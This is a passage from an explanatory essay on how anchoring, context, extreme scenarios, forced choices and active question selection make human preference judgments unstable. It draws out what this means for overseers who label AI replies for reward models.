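| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers bid more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They knew which product they valued more, but apparently not how much either was worth to them.

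Participants may just have been unsure what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues tested something that has no market price and that people could try first. They played 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people, most of them students. They asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no figure to the rest. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

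People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who had heard no figure asked for 44. People asked for more to hear longer sounds, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths. The gap between the groups did not shrink over the nine rounds, although participants could hear the sound again and everyone faced the same range of offers. Plott's hypothesis predicts that this experience would bring the groups closer together.

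The gap between people given low and high starting figures also persisted in an auction. In groups of six to eight, 53 students first considered a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Bids within each group converged, but for a 60-second sound they averaged 67 cents after the low figure and $2.11 after the high one.

### How an arbitrary answer leads to consistent ones

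Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. Their account, like one of the explanations of preference reversals, starts from a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. She would accept the average wine at $3 and refuse it at $40. But her social security number ends in 25, so she is asked about $25, which is inside both ranges. She has to answer even though her values don't determine what to say, and for some passing reason she says yes.

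She now treats that answer as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so she would buy that at $25 too. When she names the most she would pay for each, both prices will be above $25, and the rare wine's will be higher. If she had said no at the start, she would have priced the average wine below $25, and her later answers could have been just as consistent with each other.

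In another experiment, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered a different payment before pricing each one.

| Payments considered, in order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

By the third sound, both groups had considered the same three figures, but the first group still asked for less. It would have asked for more if the latest figure had mattered most.

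The size of the payment also became much more important to the students within a few minutes, which suggests they had acquired a standard. At the first sound, 55% of those offered 10 cents were willing to listen again, compared with 73% of those offered 90 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. At the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%.

Someone who saw only the answers that followed the 50-cent figure would see prices rise steadily with the length of the sound, and might conclude that people had a stable dislike of each second of noise. Ariely and colleagues could see that the starting level was arbitrary only because they had given other people a different figure. They also cite the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that shoppers choosing at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product when its price rose.

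Checking whether an overseer contradicts herself has the same problem. Someone who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never make circular choices, whatever her first answer was. Her consistency could come from a value she held before the session or from that first answer.

In one experiment, Ariely and colleagues had students rank the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the ranking did not depend on the figure they had considered. But the anchor did matter when 59 people had to choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for up to 162.

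### Whether the effect replicates

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer, paid volunteers and some different products. They found little or no anchoring effect for the products, and none for simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100.

Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List then repeated the noise experiment. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents. This difference was roughly half the original and not statistically significant, and they described it as a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that the new data were too imprecise to tell whether the effect had replicated.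 The original effect was 0.94 standard deviations and the new one 0.26, but its confidence interval extended to 0.64. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports three new experiments, all of which found anchoring, and pools their results with earlier ones. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides) combines 53 studies of buying and selling prices. The table shows how strongly the number people considered correlated with the price they named.

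| Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original product experiment | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling prices | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying prices | About 0 |
| Yoon and colleagues, pooled | 0.27 |
| Li and colleagues, all 53 studies | 0.27 |
| Li and colleagues, openly random numbers | 0.21 |
| Li and colleagues, numbers with some relevance to the item | 0.42 |

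Maniadis had taken part in both weak replications, and Yoon's team had found the effect repeatedly, but their two analyses produced the same average effect, which was smaller than the original result. A correlation of 0.21 means that a random number accounts for about 4% of the variation in prices, so the threefold difference in keyboard bids is not typical.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten of 2,601 results from all kinds of numerical judgments, seems to conflict with this. They found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between people given high and low anchors, and it remained large after they corrected for publication bias. At that size, the typical person in the high group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low group. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers. On the same scale, the correlation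 of 0.21 for random numbers corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.4, and the correlation of 0.42 for relevant ones to roughly 0.9. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing anchors that people had reason to ignore with anchors that seemed informative.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* supports this explanation with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people. Anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, and more effect when they were more extreme. They also had less effect on people who felt they knew more about the subject.

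Two anchors can both be so high that the difference between them has little effect on people's answers. This may explain why the random numbers in the weak replications, many of which were far above what the products were worth, didn't work well despite the finding about extreme anchors. In one of the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, 91% of students would pay no more than about $25 for a box of chocolates. Someone who considers $40 and someone who considers $90 will both think the price absurd, and may then name similar prices. Across the studies that Yoon and colleagues pooled, anchoring was stronger for products where the anchors covered more of the range that people would pay.

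This does not fully explain the results of Fudenberg and colleagues, whose random numbers also did not move bids for a keyboard that people valued at about $30. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the source of the number (a social security card or a deck of cards) or the setting (a classroom or a laboratory) mattered, but neither accounted for the gap. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) also reports that an openly random price did not shift people's valuations of a bottle of wine, even with a large sample.

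Random numbers probably have a small effect on the prices people give, and sometimes none. Even a small effect counts against the view that people simply report a value they already hold, because a random number shouldn't change that value. For most practical purposes, though, anchors that seem relevant are the main concern.

### Whether the shifts last

Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, followed 150 students for up to eight weeks. At first, each extra dollar in a random price they had been shown raised their bids by 24 cents. After a week the effect had fallen by about half, and it stayed at roughly that level at four and eight weeks. Most students could no longer remember the price, and those who did were no more affected by it.

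The students might have been repeating their earlier bids. In the first session of a second experiment with 628 people, half answered only the yes-or-no question about the random price. When they named a price for the first time a week later, the random price affected them about as much as it affected people who had named one immediately.

A third experiment included people who had considered no number, which showed what was left of each anchor after a week.

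| Number considered | Bid at once, compared with no number | Bid a week later, compared with no number |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $18.47 lower | $13.30 lower |
| Middle | $6.50 lower | $6.95 lower |
| High | $5.27 higher | No clear difference |

Low anchors had a lasting effect, but high ones did not. People given low or medium anchors also changed their bids less between sessions than people given no anchor. An anchor can therefore make answers more stable without bringing them closer to what people would otherwise have said.

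Other constructed preferences seem to disappear quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a cubicle, a private office and a short or long commute. The students then chose between two imaginary offers, one with better pay and holidays and the other with a better office and commute. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

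When the students chose a job, they rated its features more favourably than before and those of the rejected job less favourably. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average rating in favour of the chosen job rose from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from the original rating. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. By then, three of the four groups had returned to their original ratings; the exception was the students who had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair.

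One result from the first experiment fits less well with the idea that the changes are temporary. The students also rated the importance of each type of feature from 0 to 8. Their ratings for features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6, and were still only 4.8 a week later. The sample was small, but the result matters because a developer who asks about a conflict between values wants to learn how much weight someone gives each consideration.

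Simon and colleagues also found that the changes exaggerated people's existing preferences rather than reversing them. They expect changes to last longer when people keep returning to a decision or face something new to them. In their experiments, students learned that both companies had moved away, so they had no reason to think about the offers again. An overseer who labels a comparison and moves on similarly has little reason to think about it again, although the scenario may well be new to her.

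### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. Yoon and Fong cite work by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which such changes were still present two and a half to three years later. They also cite a study in which learning about other people's preferences still had effects after four months, and other research in which people kept opinions they had adopted from others for no more than three days.

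In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out that the usual experiment can make choosing appear to change people's preferences even when it doesn't. Suppose an overseer values one reply at 7 and another at 5, but small errors lead her to rate both at 6. The researchers treat the replies as equally good and ask her to choose. She will probably choose the one she values at 7. When she rates them again, her errors will on average cancel out, and the ratings will move towards 7 and 5. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings missed, but the researchers could mistake the new gap in ratings for an effect of choosing.

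In Chen and Risen's test, people rated the items twice before choosing. Ratings of the items they later chose and rejected still moved apart, before any choice could have caused it. This does not prove that choosing never changes preferences, and Sharot's group argued that earlier preferences could not explain their own findings. But a simple comparison of ratings before and after a choice is weak evidence that the choice changed people's preferences.

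The critique may also apply to the job experiments. A student longing for a holiday that day might have chosen the job with more holiday and also rated holidays highly, with neither answer affecting the other. The longing could have passed within a week. In any case, Simon and colleagues think most of the change happens before people decide, as their ratings and emerging choice influence each other.

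Random anchors avoid this problem because a person's tastes cannot affect which number she draws. Yoon and Fong's experiments are therefore better evidence that questioning can have a lasting effect on what people say they want.

### Why it matters how long a shift lasts

Suppose an overseer prefers a kind but dishonest reply because of a scenario she judged earlier that afternoon. If the effect is gone by the following week, the questioning has distorted the data without changing her. Her label stays in the training set, so the reward model learns from a preference she no longer has. The developer could discover this by asking her again later.

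If the anchoring lasts, the overseer will probably give the same answer when the developer asks again. The developer may take this as a sign that she held the value all along. The reward model would then predict her answers well, but partly because the questioning had changed her.

The price experiments suggest that both can happen at once. About half the anchoring effect disappeared within a week and the rest remained. Asking people again after a week would therefore have exposed only about half of it.

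### From prices to moral judgments

We can only infer that these results apply to overseers, since the participants were pricing keyboards, listening to noises and comparing jobs. The inference is most plausible when overseers give numerical scores. If an overseer has no clear idea what 40 out of 100 means for harmfulness, her first score may be fairly arbitrary, and she may then score more harmful replies above it and less harmful ones below it.

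Direct comparisons should be safer because they don't depend on the level at which an overseer starts scoring. The students in the first experiment agreed almost unanimously about which wine was better, but that comparison was easy. A conflict between honesty and kindness is more like the choice between the noise and the vinegar drink. An overseer who accepts a white lie in her first such conflict may have set a precedent for how much honesty she will give up for kindness in the next one.

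Some moral judgments should be less prone to anchoring. Anchors have less effect on people who feel they know the subject, and the trolley experiments found that order barely changed people's condemnation of pushing a man to his death. But if an overseer is undecided, earlier scenarios could affect her more than a random number would, because they seem relevant. They may also give her good reasons to change her mind, which a social security number cannot.

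Asking overseers to think harder might not stop their first answers from anchoring later ones. Yoon and Fong describe earlier experiments on factual questions in which anchoring lasted at least a week, unless people were distracted when they first considered the anchor number. If moral judgments work the same way, an overseer who thinks carefully about an arbitrary first answer may be more likely to keep it.

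## Do extreme scenarios shift the judgment of ordinary ones?

An extreme scenario can act as an anchor and pull later answers towards itself, but it can also push them away. A mildly insulting reply may look quite harmful among polite ones and almost harmless after a batch of death threats. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula to predict the size of such shifts.

### Range-frequency theory

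Parducci thought that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items around it, and partly by how many of those items it exceeds. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formula:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the item's distance above the lowest item, as a fraction of the distance from the lowest to the highest. F is the fraction of the other items that rank below this one. The weight w sets how much R matters compared with F, and experiments suggest it is about 0.5.

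Suppose an overseer rates how harmful five scenarios are in one session, and one of them has a severity of 40. Her rating of that scenario depends on the other four.

| Severities in the session | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, **40**, 50 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10, **40**, 80, 90, 100 | 30/90 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.29 |

On a seven-point scale, that is the difference between 5.5 and about 2.8. The severity-80 scenario in the harsher session scores only 0.64, so a developer who pooled the two sessions would conclude that it was less harmful than the severity-40 scenario in the milder session.

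### Whether the value moves or only the scale

The overseer may think just as badly of the scenario in both sessions but rate it differently. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), who asked people to rate imaginary students on their exam scores, write a rating as a function of the item's subjective value, and in their notation context changes only the function. On this reading, "harmful" means something like "harmful for this batch", much as a teacher grading on a curve gives a B to work that would get an A in a weaker class. A developer could then correct the ratings by putting the same few reference scenarios into every session.

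Some evidence suggests that the mix of examples people see can change their judgments as well as the labels they use. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged how similar colours were without naming them. Their judgments still depended on whether the colours were split evenly between two categories or 90% came from one. This is only weak evidence that extreme scenarios could make people care less about dishonesty, because judging how similar two colours are is very different from deciding how much dishonesty matters.

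Pairwise comparison avoids a shifting scale because the overseer judges both scenarios in the same context. The more severe scenario always has the higher R and the higher F, so the theory never predicts that she will reverse their order.

Conflicts between values are different, because each reply is worse in one respect. Suppose a kind reply is 30 points more dishonest than a blunt reply, and the blunt reply is 25 points more unkind. If both qualities have a range of 40 in the session, the dishonesty counts for 0.75 (30/40) and the unkindness for 0.63 (25/40), so the overseer picks the blunt reply. A few outrageous lies earlier in the session could stretch the range of dishonesty to 90. The same dishonesty would then count for only 0.33 (30/90), and she would pick the kind reply.

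The evidence from shoppers does not support that prediction. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, cite an experiment by Joel Huber and Christopher Puto in which stretching the range of one attribute had no significant effect on what people chose. The rate at which the options traded one attribute for another did affect their choices.

Simonson and Tversky tested this with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs. Everyone eventually faced choices in which an extra coupon cost $10 in cash. Of the people who had earlier seen coupons priced at $5, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen a price of $15. The earlier prices gave them no information about what a coupon was worth to them. The choices also had real stakes, because one randomly drawn participant would actually receive a gift they had chosen. In similar experiments with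 other products, a single earlier comparison had an effect of about the same size.

An overseer could respond to edge cases in the same way. After she considers a scenario in which only a terrible lie would bring someone a little comfort, a white lie that brings a lot of comfort may seem more acceptable than it otherwise would. She would make the same judgment in a direct comparison, so correcting a rating scale would not remove the effect.

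### Extra options that change the choice between the others

Extreme options also matter when people see them alongside the others. Simonson and Tversky asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras and gave another group a third, more expensive camera as well.

| Camera | Share choosing it, two cameras | Share choosing it, three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
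| $469.99 | Not offered | 21% |

The cheapest camera lost more than half its share when the expensive one was added. If each person simply picked the camera they valued most, the expensive one should have taken buyers mainly from the $239.99 camera, which it resembles more. Simonson and Tversky call this result extremeness aversion. They think people weigh an option's disadvantages more heavily than its advantages, and the middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either neighbour. Researchers call the middle option's gain on both neighbours the compromise effect.

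An extreme option can shift choices even when it isn't available. In an earlier experiment by Simonson, people chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. When only these two were listed, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share rose to 66% when the list also included an out-of-stock 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40% when the out-of-stock battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk. Guidelines that illustrate a scale with an outrageous example might influence overseers in the same way, even if they never judge a reply nearly as extreme.

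People sometimes avoid only one extreme. When Simonson and Tversky offered a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, people split 51% to 49%. Adding a $64.99 model cut the cheapest player's share to 9%, while the most expensive still got 43%. Simonson and Tversky suggest that people care more about avoiding the worst quality than the highest price, because quality is the point of the purchase. By analogy, an overseer who considers honesty the main purpose of a reply might stop choosing the least honest option once a middle one is added, but still accept the bluntest.

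*Seemingly More Extreme*, which reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, calls extremeness aversion "incredibly robust" and cites a 2016 meta-analysis. But its own experiments found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because a larger set often contains several options near each end and none of them stands out. Simonson and Tversky also reported that adding a clearly inferior option makes the one that beats it more popular, but a later team could not reproduce that effect in any study it knew of that had used realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

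The compromise effect might be sensible behaviour. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a proposal that shoppers are unsure what they want but know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone with average tastes would then infer from the range on offer that the middle option will suit them. Simonson and Tversky found some evidence against this when they repeated the camera experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras. Both groups then had the same information about the market, but the effect remained. *Extending Compromise Models* favours the view that people construct the preference from the options in front of them.

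Developers face the same practical problem either way. Suppose overseers divide evenly between a tactful criticism of a user's poem and outright flattery. Adding a brutal criticism makes the tactful one the middle option. If the tactful criticism gained as much as the middle camera did, overseers who chose one of the original two replies would pick it 72% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model would score it about 0.95 points above the flattery instead of level with it. The score is supposed to depend only on the reply, but part of it would come from the presence of a third reply that few overseers wanted.

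### What happens when violations become rare or common

Overseers usually judge a long stream of items, and the mix can change as the system in training improves. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied such a change in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Participants judged 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum fell from 50% to 6%. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the judgments of people who saw a constant mix did not change.

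The shift still occurred when people were warned that blue dots would become rarer, asked to be consistent, or offered a bonus of $10 for the five most consistent participants. Compared with people who got no instruction to be consistent, the bonus group shifted somewhat less and the group that was only asked to be consistent shifted somewhat more.

Levari and colleagues then had 84 students act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. A typical ambiguous proposal involved giving participants a plant that causes itching, telling them it was a remedy for itching, and recording their reaction. An unethical one involved asking participants to lick a frozen piece of human faeces. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected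 ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while the other students did not.

Range-frequency theory can explain how extreme scenarios shift the judgment of ordinary ones. Suppose an overseer sees ten replies with severities from 10 to 100, including a borderline one at 50, and marks a reply as a violation if its judged severity, J, is above 0.5.

| Stream of ten replies | Replies milder than the borderline one | Replies worse than it | J for the borderline reply |
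|---|---|---|---|
| Violations rare | 7 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Violations common | 2 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Violations rare, but the worst has severity 200 | 7 | 2 | 0.49 |

She marks the borderline reply as a violation only in the first stream. The last row matches a later result. According to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared if the rare items also became more extreme, so that ambiguous ones kept their relative position.

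A developer who searches for edge cases will probably show overseers many violations, some of them very severe. Their frequency and severity both lower J for an ordinary violation, so overseers should become more lenient about it. When they return to everyday conversations, where violations are rare, they should become stricter again. The reward model would then receive opposite labels for similar replies, with nothing in the data to explain why. If overseers grow stricter as the system improves, the number of violations they report will understate the improvement.

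There is less evidence for greater leniency than for greater strictness. Levari and colleagues tested a rising share only with dots, on 22 students, who became less willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became more common. In the trolley experiments, people became stricter. They judged diverting the boxcar more harshly after they had condemned pushing a man into its path. The results may differ because a single principle can cover both trolley cases, while the items in a long stream have little in common. If so, one shocking scenario that gives an overseer a rule could make her stricter about similar cases, and a hundred unrelated scenarios could make her more lenient about everything.

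It is also unclear whether anyone's concept of "unethical" changes. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (2020), Devine, Neumann and colleagues repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults, and the older adults shifted less in both. Devine and colleagues explain the difference with a model by Robert Wilson, in which each answer depends on the current item and a fading memory of recent items and answers. Recent items push the answer the opposite way, so a run of harmless proposals makes the next one look worse. Recent answers encourage repetition, which works against the shift, and older adults repeated their answers more. The model doesn't require a lasting change in anyone's values, and it implies that recent items bias answers even when the mix of items stays constant.

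Other findings make the direction of the drift hard to predict. Albrecht and Spektor note that judgments of body size shifted for women's bodies but not for men's, which a general mechanism would not explain. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report that people searching for rare visual targets become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target and miss more of the real ones. An overseer looking for one dangerous sentence in a long transcript may be in the same position. Unlike the ethics board, she is judging a matter of fact, whether the sentence is there.

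AI overseers might drift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network later recognised only 61% of the items in that category and assigned the rest to the common one. A network that small is a poor guide to a large language model, but a developer who mixes human and AI labels shouldn't assume both have the same bias.

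### Dilemmas that leave out the preferred answer

An extreme dilemma can affect answers more simply, by excluding the answer people want to give. The Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, showed people accidents in which a self-driving car had to kill one of two groups. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and the researchers calculated how much each feature affected the choices. They reported that people preferred, among other things, to save the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people.

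In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, asking about each feature separately. About half had to say which group the car should kill, while the rest could also say that it should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

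The two figures are compatible. Someone who thinks sex should not matter can still use it as a tie-breaker when the victims are otherwise alike, and participants' tie-breakers mostly favoured women. In the Moral Machine itself, which varied eight other features as well as sex, the preference for saving women was weak. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would put saving women about 2 points above saving men, the same gap as if the same share of people had chosen women out of strong conviction.

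Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defended the Moral Machine, which they had run. They pointed out that participants who thought age should not count could have ignored it and based their decisions on the other features. If millions had done so, the analysis would have shown no preference about age. They also objected that Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could have read "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people," which would describe the same policy but attract fewer people.

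Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this objection in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. In that study, 92.6% of participants still said sex should not count, and 84.7% said the same of social status. However, Awad and colleagues calculated that the new wording had reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Of the participants, 53.1% now preferred to save pedestrians who had obeyed the law over those who had not.

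Equal treatment is also the middle option between favouring one group and favouring the other, so extremeness aversion may have made it more popular, but that cannot be the main explanation. Bigman and Gray's third study had no middle option. Participants chose between a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and one whose decisions also depended on who those people were. The first car was the choice of 89.9%.

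After making 13 forced choices in Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine, users could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most settings favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. For sex, fitness and two other features on which the forced choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The sliders and the forced choices clearly conflicted only on social status. Users had tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

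The sliders are weaker evidence of a settled preference than they seem. Each one started at a position calculated from the user's forced choices, which could have anchored the answer, and users who had just saved 13 groups of people may have wanted to be consistent. The result for social status is more convincing because users moved that slider away from its starting point. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways or bring out parts of a set that is inconsistent and not yet settled.

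A forced choice doesn't necessarily create a preference out of nothing. Bigman and Gray's forced question reproduced the Moral Machine's overall pattern with different people and a simpler format, which would be unlikely if the answers were arbitrary. But a forced choice can make people appear to want a policy when they have only said what they would do if every policy they liked were unavailable.

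The same thing can happen with a pair of chatbot replies. With the grieving son, an overseer might dislike both the imitation of his father and the offer to help with a letter, and want the chatbot to ask him first what he hopes to hear. If she has to pick one of the two, her label records only which she prefers, and the reward model gets no information about the reply she wanted. The developer could let her reject both or write her own. If she writes her own, the developer doesn't have to describe the alternative, and so can't make it more attractive by leaving out a word like "kill".

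## Are answers least stable in the cases that active selection picks?

Even a well-designed answer format will produce unreliable labels if the developer keeps asking questions that overseers answer differently from one day to the next. Active selection could cause this problem because it picks comparisons that the learner is uncertain about, and the overseer may be uncertain about them too.

However, the two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same forecast. The learner may estimate a 50% chance that an overseer prefers honest criticism of a poem to flattery simply because training has just begun. After hundreds of answers, it may still estimate a 50% chance that she will accept the imitation of the grieving son's father, because she is torn.

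### Two rules for choosing the next question

A learner predicts which of two replies an overseer will pick. Its estimated decision boundary separates the comparisons where it predicts she will pick the first reply from those where it predicts she will pick the second. A simple form of active selection gives her the comparison nearest this boundary, where the learner's prediction is closest to a tie.

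Early on, the learner's estimated boundary is in the wrong place, so the overseer answers many of the predicted ties firmly, and her answers help to correct the estimate. As the estimate improves, more of the cases the nearest-boundary rule picks are real ties for her.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) instead uses the information formula of Houlsby and colleagues. This formula discounts the noise expected in an answer, so it ignores cases where every hypothesis predicts a tie.

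BALD can still pick cases near the overseer's close calls. Suppose the learner has inferred that a unit of kindness is worth 1 point to her, and that a unit of honesty is worth either 1.8 or 2.2 points.

| Comparison | Honest reply chosen, if honesty is worth 1.8 | Honest reply chosen, if honesty is worth 2.2 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units more honest, against 3 units kinder | 92% | 97% | 0.01 bits |
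| 3 units more honest, against 6 units kinder | 35% | 65% | 0.06 bits |

The comparison with 6 units of kindness is about five times as informative, and it is a fairly close call for the overseer whichever hypothesis is right. At the start, BALD can get a lot of information from questions she would answer firmly. Once it has estimated her rough priorities, only fine distinctions remain, and she may find those hard as well.

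BALD also depends on the learner's assumptions about noise. In the table, the learner assumes that the overseer's choices reflect how much she values honesty, with some random error. If she actually decides such cases based on whichever scenario she read last, her answer is not evidence of how much she values honesty, but the learner will still adjust its estimate of that value.

Language-model researchers also use other selection rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* selected first by the language model's own uncertainty, then filtered pairs of replies by the gap between their predicted rewards.

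### How stable people are on close calls

The best evidence on whether people waver more over close calls comes from repeatedly asking them about kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. In the larger of their two studies, six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

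The researchers had designed three of the repeated comparisons to be easy and three to be divisive. On the easy ones, people departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. On the divisive ones, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. The smaller study included one comparison that divided people to a similar degree, and the figure there was 10%. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18%.)

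These averages are far from what random answering would produce. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would depart from the more common result about 41% of the time. But people differed a lot. On the divisive comparisons, some always gave the same answer and others split evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six comparisons.

The public may be divided on a comparison that each person finds easy, so Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how close each comparison was for each participant. They used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight the participant gave to features such as years on the waiting list, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the divisive comparisons, participants' answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap between scores was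 0.43).

The number of features on which the options differed did not explain the instability as well. In one easy comparison, the options differed on all five features, as in the three divisive ones, yet people's answers were 99% stable. Haste was not an obvious cause either, because people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. On one comparison, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers.

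The researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated answers themselves, which weakens the evidence for the correlation with closeness. If someone split evenly on a comparison, those answers would pull the model towards a tie there. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by some of the same researchers (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues), avoided this by estimating each person's weights only from the other comparisons. It covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, and their answers were still less stable when the comparison was close to their estimated boundary.

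The larger study also varied the trade-offs. In the simplest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In others, the features were split two against two or four against four. People's answers were more stable in the simplest comparisons. The researchers set these trade-offs in advance, so the difference can't be an artefact of the model they fitted afterwards.

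Philosophers have found a similar pattern in judgments about knowledge. In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) told people about a man whose brain was rewired by a falling rock, so that he is always right about the temperature without knowing why. People were less willing to say that he knows the temperature after reading about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after reading about someone who clearly lacks it. In *On Intuitional Stability*, Wright (2010) found such order effects in unclear cases but not in clear ones. People were also less confident about the cases where answers shifted. A developer may therefore be able to use an overseer's low confidence as a sign that her answer is unstable, although philosophers who said they had stable opinions about trolley cases were no less affected by order than the others.

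A person's answers can vary even when her values are settled. Boerstler and colleagues point out that she may be indifferent between two patients and pick either one, while her way of deciding stays the same. They also recognise that this instability is a problem for active selection, because the answers that change are those to hard comparisons, which reveal the most about where a person's boundary lies.

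Neither kidney study used active selection; the scenarios were random, apart from the repeated comparisons and attention checks. The results show that people waver more near their boundary, but they don't show how people would answer a whole session of questions from that region.

### Simulated people whose answers vary

Keswani and colleagues simulated decision-makers to test how instability affects active selection. Most of these decision-makers gave each feature of a patient a random weight between −1 and 1, added up the results, and chose the patient with the higher total. The learner asked between 5 and 50 questions, then predicted choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers compared the nearest-boundary rule and BALD with random questioning, averaging over 50 decision-makers in each condition.

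In one set of simulations, the decision-makers changed their preferences partway through. Some began to use only the feature that had mattered most to them, or only a randomly chosen one. Others went from one feature to all of them, or switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods did better than random questioning until the change. After that, how they compared depended mainly on the number of features and how late the change came.

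| Simulated difficulty | BALD, compared with random questions | Nearest-boundary rule, compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change, 5 features | Often better again within 10 to 20 questions | Slower to recover |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often similar or worse | Often similar or worse |
| Decisions follow if-then rules, few features | Similar or worse | Similar or worse |
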